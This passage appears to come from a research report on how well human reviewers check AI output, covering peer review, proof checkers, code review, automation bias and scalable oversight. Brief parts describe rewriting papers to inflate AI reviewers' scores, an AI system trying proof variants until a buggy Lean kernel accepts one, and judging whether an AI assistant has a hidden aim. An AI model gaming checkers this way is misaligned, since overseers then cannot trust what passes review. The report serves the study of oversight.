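A steady number of reviews per paper can hide a shortage of human reviewing. ICLR 2026 had 75,800 reviews for 19,490 papers, or 3.9 each, in line with the steady ratio of about four that Gan reported. But *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection tool labelled 15,899 of those reviews, or 21%, as AI-generated. Without them, each paper had about 3.1 reviews. The true figure could be higher or lower, because detection tools make mistakes in both directions.

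Baumann and colleagues used AI agents based on GPT-5.1 and a Claude model to review 60 ICLR papers, then compared these reviews with the human ones. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers.

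The AI reviews were also repetitive. One stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A second review adds little if it raises the same points as the first. The effect was much weaker in the real ICLR reviews, where the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

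AI reviewers were easy to influence. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model papers along with their AI reviews and asked it to rewrite the papers. The rewrites changed the style but not the science, and AI reviewers scored them 0.45 points higher on average. Authors could do this without breaking any conference's current rules.

Another comparison, based on ICLR papers, is less convincing. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so about 71% of the time. But the committee relied on the human reviewers' scores to make its decisions, so the comparison partly measures how closely the committee followed its reviewers. Human review is also an imperfect standard, since a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, before chatbots were in wide use, showed that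 a paper's acceptance depended a lot on which reviewers it got.

The AAAI conference supplied an AI review alongside the human reviews in 2026, and in a large survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors. But they also judged the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. The models in the ICLR comparison are now about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

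Incentives explain much of what went wrong with the reviews. Reviewers have good reason to finish quickly because they are unpaid, nobody outside the committee sees how careful they were, and some conferences now require authors to review. At ICML 2026, authors could choose a policy that banned their reviewers from using language models. The organisers put watermarks in the PDFs to detect violations and flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking a ban that the reviewers had explicitly accepted. They rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions.

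An audit of the conference gives some idea of what reviewers miss. Scott reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran an event in which people and AI agents tried to reproduce ICML 2026 papers. They attempted 2,226 papers and disproved or contested at least one claim in 23% of them. A contested claim may still be correct, and in 242 of the papers independent teams reached opposite verdicts on the same claims. There is also no similar audit from before the surge in submissions, so the 23% does not show that reviewing has got worse.

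In one case from the audit, the organisers had named a paper a "spotlight", an honour for the strongest work, although one reviewer had admitted to not checking all the proofs carefully. Agents later found an error in one of the proofs. The committee had accepted the paper despite the reviewer's admission because it had no rule requiring someone to check proofs before acceptance.

### Hundreds of mathematical results at once

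Mathematics has the same difficulty with proofs, and fewer people can check each one. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Those without a machine-checked proof need a specialist to follow the whole argument, so their number matters more than the total.

Review is probably limited by the number of specialists in each subfield, not by the profession's total reading time. Suppose the release contained 300 results, half of them machine-checked, and a specialist needed a full week for each of the others. Checking them would take 150 weeks, or about three years of one person's work, which is little for a field with tens of thousands of researchers. But perhaps only a dozen people know a given subfield well enough to judge a new proof in it, and if ten of the results fall in that subfield, those dozen people have to check all ten.

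Mathematicians who are able to check a proof also have to want to, and they get much less recognition for confirming someone else's theorem than for proving their own. A claimed solution to a famous problem attracts careful readers within days, because experts want to know the answer or be the first to find a mistake, while an obscure lemma may wait for years. In a large release of results, reviewers are therefore likely to check most of the important ones and few of the rest. This is a reasonable way to use scarce expertise as long as nobody treats an unread result as established and builds on it.

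A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without anyone learning why. People still have to work out which results are interesting and how they connect to what mathematicians already know.

### Office work

Offices rarely log their work as thoroughly as software teams do, so there is less good evidence on how well people check AI output. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, revisits one of the best-designed studies, a field experiment released as a working paper in 2023 and published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On a task the researchers had chosen because the model would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage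 points less likely to reach the correct answer.

The consultants had enough time, and most of those without AI found the answer, so they had the skill to find it too. Wrong answers got through even though there was little work to review, which makes this a different failure from a backlog of unread work. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the task is weak evidence of what AI gets wrong now, but people can make the same mistake with any system whose faults they can't predict.

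The experiment measured only the person who used the AI, not the colleagues who would later have received the work. *AI Debt* (2026), a conceptual article without new data, argues that recipients often do the extra work, as when a manager, teacher or judge has to check, correct or reject a document that its sender never verified. If an employee saves an hour by sending out an unchecked AI report, and five colleagues then each spend 20 minutes correcting it, the organisation loses 40 minutes overall, but a survey that asked only the employee would record a gain.

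The sender in that example could have checked the report with less effort than the five recipients, but had no incentive to. Employers may make this problem worse if they expect more output from everyone who has AI. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, found that employees with AI at one US technology company took on more tasks and worked faster, Scientific American reported. The study did not measure checking, but people who fill the time they save with new tasks have less time to check the old ones.

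### Where review seems to have kept up

Some evidence from open-source software points the other way. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked pull requests from five coding agents after developers merged them into popular GitHub projects. The agents' code was no more likely than human code to contain patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. It also needed no more follow-up work per line, and in several cases less.

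The differences between agents were much larger than the difference between agents and people. The odds that developers later undid a change were 0.50 times the baseline for the best agent and 1.31 times the same baseline for the worst. A project that uses a good agent can probably review its work less strictly than one that uses a bad agent, so a single figure for "AI-generated code" doesn't help a maintainer much.

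These results may arise because agents write conservative code that follows familiar patterns, or because people give them small, well-specified tasks. The study could not separate these explanations. If the second is right, checking kept up because people had limited what there was to check. The study also measured follow-up work per line, so if agents help a project write 30% more code and each line needs as much repair as before, total repair work still rises by 30%. Reviewers were already busy, since a pull request from GitHub's Copilot agent took several human reviews, and for some agents automated reviews outnumbered human ones.

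In mid-2025, one mid-sized company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 they were merging them at 2.09 times the earlier rate, according to data covering 802 developers. People or automated tools approved all of those changes, but Vaughan (2026), a software blogger, passes on the researchers' warning that review statistics become an unreliable sign of human oversight once automation does most of the reviewing. Vaughan also cites a study that found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no human review.

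A short queue can therefore mean that reviewers are coping or that they have stopped looking. The code's later performance is better evidence. In the GitHub projects, the merged code held up about as well as human code, which suggests that agents, tests and human review together were good enough for bounded tasks. For the company, a doubled merge rate shows only that approvals kept pace. To find out whether checking also kept pace, the company could have engineers thoroughly review a random sample of merged changes without knowing what the first reviewer had decided.

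## Why attentive reviewers still miss errors

The consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer had the time to check it and the skill to find the right one. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1940s, first in radar operators and later in pilots, baggage screeners and radiologists. Their experiments identified four effects that matter for reviewing AI output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it independently. Complacency is monitoring a system less closely because it nearly always works. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as a task goes on, and the low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. All four can affect a reviewer in the same session, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

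### Following a machine against the evidence

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, leads to errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both in a simulated cockpit. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate.

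The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it on an average of 3.92 of those six, and only one student never followed it.

The students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so too much faith in it does not explain these errors. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, so removing it to prevent automation bias would have led to more errors overall.

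People make commission errors in different ways. Some never look at the other instruments, some look and discount what they see, and some look without taking it in. Requiring reviewers to open the source document before approving an AI summary helps only those who would not otherwise have looked.

### Complacency

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together studies of automation from aviation, medicine and the military. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises their conclusion that complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide limited attention. People are most likely to skip independent checks when under mental load.

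In the classic 1993 experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people carry out flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People caught far more of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught most failures in both conditions.

Shifting attention from a reliable system to other work is usually sensible, but it is hard to know when to shift it back. Someone who supervises five agents always has other work, so the conditions that produced complacency in the experiment are normal in that job.

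### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, British radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they had been on watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, describes how Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory at the Royal Air Force's request. Volunteers watched a clock hand move in steps and reported when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

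*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that rarity alone makes people miss more targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in the study's artificial baggage-screening task, people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

Reviewing a document is more like the baggage task than Mackworth's clock. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments used fleeting signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A lapse of a few seconds therefore need not cause a miss, but attention still matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses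 of the rare targets to mind wandering.

Expertise does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested breast-screening specialists on the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a test where it was common. The settings may also have differed in other ways, since people can behave differently when they know they are being tested.

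People looking for several kinds of target can also spot the common kinds but miss the rare ones. Players of a screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often finds wrong dates in AI reports may therefore still miss the one report that reverses the result of a clinical trial.

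### Two reasons for a missed error

A reviewer's catch rate reflects both sensitivity and criterion, which signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity is the ability to tell good work from bad, and the criterion is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before flagging an item. A reviewer may miss an error because it looked no different from sound work, or because it looked slightly odd and the reviewer let it pass.

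Researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′, from two rates:

d′ = z(share of flawed items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer is guessing.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are flawed. A reviewer who catches 80% of the flawed items and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 sound ones raises about 58 flags. Eight of these are correct, and two flawed items get through. The reviewer's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5, which is fairly good. Yet about six out of seven flags are false alarms, which may tempt colleagues to stop taking them seriously.

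If fatigue cuts the reviewer's catch rate to 50%, five flawed items get through instead of two. The number of false alarms depends on how fatigue has affected the reviewer.

| | Rested | Tired: lower sensitivity | Tired: stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed items caught | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Flawed items missed | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Sound items flagged | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 9% | 44% |
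| d′ | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

A manager who saw only the flags might conclude that the reviewer in the last column had improved, because nearly half of the objections were now correct. *Beyond detection rate* warns that the catch rate alone is misleading because it hides changes in the criterion. A reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen needs rest, training or better tools, while one whose criterion has shifted may only need more encouragement to object.

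Researchers still disagree about which of these changes causes the vigilance decrement. According to the National Research Council chapter, the cause is often a shift in the criterion, and sensitivity falls mainly when signals are faint, events come quickly or the task strains memory. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research and concludes that some reported losses of sensitivity were artefacts. When false alarms are already close to zero, they can barely fall further, so a stricter criterion looks like lower sensitivity. People who stop watching for a while produce a similar pattern. Klein and Feltmate still hold that sensitivity sometimes declines.

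### Why better AI can make each remaining error harder to catch

When an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and a sensible reviewer objects less readily. In the example above, the rested reviewer's criterion is the best one if missing an error is about 36 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Now suppose a better system makes one error per 1,000 items instead of ten. A suspicious-looking item is much more likely to be sound, so a reviewer who is just as able and careful, and who weighs misses and false alarms the same way, should demand stronger evidence before objecting. The theory then predicts that the false-alarm rate will be 0.5% and that the chance of missing any particular error will rise from 20% to 54%.

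The better system still reduces missed errors from 2 to about 0.5 per 1,000 items, but this roughly fourfold drop is smaller than the tenfold drop in errors the system makes.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity stays the same, but there are reasons to expect it to fall. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that as AI systems become more accurate, reviewers spend less effort judging their output, largely because they check less of it. The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. A system that no longer invents court cases may still cite a real case for a point the case did not decide, and a reviewer has to read the judgment to notice.

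Missing errors can also lead reviewers to miss more of them. Reviewers learn how common errors are mostly from the ones they find, so someone who misses half of them will think the system makes half as many as it does and become even less inclined to object. Feedback on every missed error would prevent this misjudgment, but many organisations never find out which errors their reviewers missed.

### Experiments with language models

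*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of error-spotting. Fifty people checked GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. Some of the solutions contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Depending on how the solution was laid out, participants located 52% to 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% to 20.8% of the correct solutions.

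These solutions were only about four steps long, and participants knew they were looking for mistakes, so they probably did better than people would in everyday reviewing. Each layout also received at most 50 judgements, which makes the individual percentages imprecise.

Physicians did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group without planted errors.

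The gap between the groups was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors, because the scores average over all six cases. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group that received the errors and 90.5% in the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the first group was right on about 62% of the cases with them. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians may never have seen the wrong advice.

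Programming students had more success. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with AI-generated code to which researchers had added small, plausible bugs. The students succeeded in 89.57% of 2,636 sessions, though this figure doesn't show what share of the planted bugs they noticed. Code is also easier to check than a diagnosis, because a student can run it and see whether it works.

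Studies of other kinds of AI advice show how much automation bias varies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

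*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, then saw the AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one, and in 29 they corrected their own mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is not directly comparable with the radiologists' figures. Time pressure did not make the switches from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

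Motivation probably explains some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers with little stake in or knowledge of the task. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also found no sign that doctors in a real clinical trial were adopting the chatbot's assessments, since their notes looked much the same with and without it. That comparison could reveal wholesale copying, but it would probably miss an occasional mistake copied from the chatbot.

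People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy made an identification and could revise it after seeing advice from an AI system. The public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, but both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Telling such people to be more suspicious might prevent them from accepting some incorrect advice but also lead them to reject more correct advice.

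### Fluent prose and confident tone

Readers tend to judge text as true when it is easy to process, according to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow*. A clumsy paragraph from a human is sometimes a warning that the writer did not understand the subject. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so the reader loses that warning.

How cautious an AI model sounds is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models warned about this in at least 91.7% of their answers to academic requests, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% of their answers to requests for practical advice. The evidence was the same in both cases, so a manager who took the confident tone as a sign of strong evidence would have been wrong. Asking the model to reconsider the causal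 relationship restored the caution in at least 71.4% of cases.

It is less clear how much a confident tone reduces error detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but finds no study that tested this directly.

The layout of a solution can affect how many of its errors reviewers find. The most popular format in Lim and colleagues' experiment set out a plan before carrying it out. Participants located 57.1% of the errors in this format, compared with 95.5% in a plain step-by-step solution. They also raised false alarms on more of the correct solutions (19.2% compared with 7.7%). Headings and a visible plan made the reasoning look organised without making its errors easier to find, so popularity is a bad basis for choosing a format for reviewers.

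Labeling a text as AI-written doesn't remove the need to check it either. Experiments cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that such labels make readers judge a text as less accurate whether or not it is true. In signal detection terms, the labels shift readers' criterion without changing their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell true text from false.

### Remedies for individual reviewers

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). Deciding first also gives reviewers something to compare the answer with. But less reliance does not guarantee better decisions. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants made a guess and then discussed the question with a language model. They moved towards the model's answer, though less when it was wrong, and there was no evidence that they ended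 up more accurate than the model alone. Showing them arguments for both possible answers did not help either. Because deciding first requires reviewers to do at least part of the work themselves, it makes most sense for a small number of important decisions.

Explanations help mainly when they make checking easy. Liu and Gao cite evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate. For example, a lawyer can check a claim in a contract summary in seconds if it links to the relevant clause, whereas a paragraph about why the summary is reliable adds reading without helping the lawyer check it.

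The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when doing so took extra work. A review tool in which approving takes one click and objecting requires a written form will therefore let more errors through.

Some evidence suggests that warnings about specific cases help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial could not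 show which part of the warning helped, and a green light on a wrong answer could easily make physicians more likely to miss the error.

Planting known errors among the real work makes errors less rare. Many countries require airport screening systems that project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners when they have found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When every 250 ordinary displays were supplemented with 50 that had a known target and feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

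Planting known errors for reviewers to find has limits. When participants had to look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. A software team that plants only misspelt variable names is therefore unlikely to make its reviewers better at finding security flaws. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

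Planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, even if they don't improve anyone's attention. A reviewer who catches 40 out of 50 has an estimated catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. That estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to spot. The team also has to remove every planted error before the work goes out.

Becker and colleagues list several attempts that failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect, including making searchers wait before answering and showing them the areas they had not yet looked at. Using two searchers has had mixed results. In some tasks, people miss rare targets because they have got into the habit of pressing "absent" too quickly, and letting them undo their last answer may help in those tasks.

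Better evidence supports shorter sessions as a remedy for fading vigilance. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in Mackworth's experiments, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, so a break after two hours comes too late to prevent it. These figures come from people watching clock hands and flashes of light, but reviewers reading a contract or a program may tire at a different rate. A team could find its own limit by planting errors at different points in a session and recording when reviewers start to miss them.

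## Judging work beyond the checker's own skill

Breaks and planted errors help reviewers who would recognise a fault if they noticed it, but do little for those who lack the knowledge to judge the work. Like the magazine editor with the proof, such a reviewer may be unable to tell a correct expert answer from an equally well-argued wrong one, even with unlimited time.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked more than 420 people recruited online several kinds of question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of postgraduate-level multiple-choice science questions, individuals answered 38.3% correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, scored 68.2%. Most of these people would have had little basis for identifying the model's wrong answers, which made up about a third of the total, and more time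 would have helped only if they had used it to learn the subject.

### When checking is easier than producing

A common reply is that checking takes less skill than producing. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. Solving a hard Sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9.

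Some famous mathematical problems are like this too. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put into its current form in 1939, concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. It held that such a function can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the function stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduced. It turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

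- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the function cannot be reversed. Showing that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere takes more work, but the algebra is routine. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* describes how the proof checker Isabelle verified both facts. Mathematicians had looked for such a function for decades, yet this one fits in a single social media post, which made it easy for others to check, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

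The Sudoku grid and the counterexample are easy to check because people agree in advance on what counts as correct, and the answer contains everything needed to test it. A research plan has neither advantage. A reviewer can confirm that the budget adds up, but whether the experiment will reveal anything depends on facts that nobody knows yet and on alternatives that the plan leaves out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. Even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output directly.

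Policy forecasts are even harder to judge. Suppose an AI system predicts that a congestion charge will cut a city's traffic by 12% within five years. Reviewers can check the data and the arithmetic, but they can't check the 12% before the city has to decide whether to introduce the charge. Even five years later, they won't know how much traffic there would have been without it.

Checking is also harder when the claim is that nothing is wrong. A reviewer can show that a program has a security flaw by finding one input that breaks it, but showing that it has none means ruling out every possible input. People who approve AI output are usually claiming that nothing is wrong with it.

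Checking is easier than producing for some work, but not for everything that AI systems now do. Catalini and colleagues suggest that this difference shaped which AI products caught on early. They note that people first adopted chat, images and short pieces of code, which took seconds to check.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which is both a formal language and a proof checker, makes a proof as easy for a computer to check as a Sudoku grid. The process has five steps:

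1. Someone writes the theorem and any new definitions in Lean's language.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, in which every step has to follow from a logical rule, a definition or a theorem that Lean has already checked.
3. Lean expands the proof into a fully detailed version.
4. A small program called the kernel tests that version against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.
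5. Lean can then list the axioms, which are the assumptions that the proof takes for granted.

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b. The proof has to supply a whole number whose double is their sum, which is a + b. The kernel then confirms that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b), using a rule of arithmetic it has already checked.

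*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that authors who do not yet have a proof can write the word "sorry" in its place and carry on. A finished proof must not depend on any such gap. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that the formal proofs OpenAI released in August 2026 contained none.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra helped to prove a stronger limit on the gaps between prime numbers, with a Lean formalisation, according to a project history published by Lean. The result is that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. A formal statement of it could read:

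For every whole number N, there are primes p and q such that N < p < q and q − p ≤ 186.

The kernel checks the whole proof, however long it is. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to examine only the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms. For OpenAI's August release, that meant reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

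The kernel itself can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour of the report.

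A second, independently written checker, nanoda, did not have that bug but had a different one. Lean (2026) warned in its release notes that a single proof could exploit both. An honest author is unlikely to write such a proof by accident, but an AI system that tries thousands of variations until the kernel accepts one might find it.

### Checking the formal statement

Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the author of the prime-gap statement forgets about N and writes:

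There are primes p and q such that p < q and q − p ≤ 186.

The primes 2 and 3 prove this, so Lean would accept the proof at once, but the theorem is worthless.

Most readers would notice the problem if it were in a single line, but real theorems often depend on definitions spread over many files. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a theorem about Brownian motion, a kind of random movement, that depends on 227 linked items. A reader has to examine 14 of them to know what the theorem means.

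One of their cases is a theorem from a statistics project about random changes over time that average zero given everything that has happened so far. An early version also required each change to be known before it happened. Only a change that is always zero satisfies both conditions, so the theorem applied to almost nothing of interest. The project's developers later corrected the definition.

Qiu and colleagues also found a mismatch in OpenAI's collection of AI-generated results. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The formal version omits the two-dimensional requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could have believed it covered the manuscript's theorem.

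AI systems can help find such mismatches but still miss many. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 projects, of which 110 differed in substance from the intended mathematics. The best of the six models they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% of the statements correctly. Calling every statement a mismatch would have scored 56%. The reference answers may contain errors, because GPT-6 Astra labelled the statements first and a person reviewed only the uncertain cases. The sample also has a higher proportion of mismatches than is typical of Lean projects, because the researchers had searched development histories for suspected problems.

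The magazine editor could therefore have Lean check the proof but would still need a mathematician to read the statement, which takes much the same expertise as reading the proof.

### Splitting a task into parts

Most work has no formal version that a computer can check. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. The main ones split the task into parts, give the checker an AI-written critique, or have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each is meant to replace a judgement that is too hard for the checker with smaller ones the checker can make.

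In a test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini split the questions it was least confident about into subtasks, about nine per question on average, and answered them. People then answered the subtasks the model was unsure about, and the model combined all the answers into one. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard academic questions and 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It fell by 41.7 points on the GPQA science questions. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from at most 30 questions.

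The gain on long texts is also weak evidence that people can oversee AI in this way, because the model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people. Participants could also overrule its other answers, but most of the improvement probably came from the model itself.

Splitting did not help with questions about deception. In some of these, participants had to decide whether an AI assistant in a conversation had a hidden aim. GPT-5-mini split a conversation about gardening into subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Splitting works when the whole is sound if every part is sound, so it fails for a research report in which every sentence is true but the opposing evidence is left out.

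On all 952 test questions, people working alone scored 49.9% and the model scored 68.9%. The best combination of the model with human answers to subtasks scored 69.2%, an improvement far too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

### AI-written critiques

A critique can tell the checker where to look. A magazine editor may not be able to follow a proof, but if an AI critic points out that the proof sets a equal to b in line one and divides by a − b in line three, the editor can see that it divides by zero. Confirming the fault takes much less mathematical skill than finding it.

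Google DeepMind ran the most detailed recent human experiments on this kind of help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups, and looked most closely at 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

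People working alone judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly, and those who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3% correctly. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did not do significantly better than those working alone. They did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. The quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong.

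The best method used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and a majority vote of people who had quotations everywhere else. It reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences, versus 87.7% for the AI alone. This is good evidence that people can still improve the results of an AI more accurate than they are, as long as they review the cases where it is weak.

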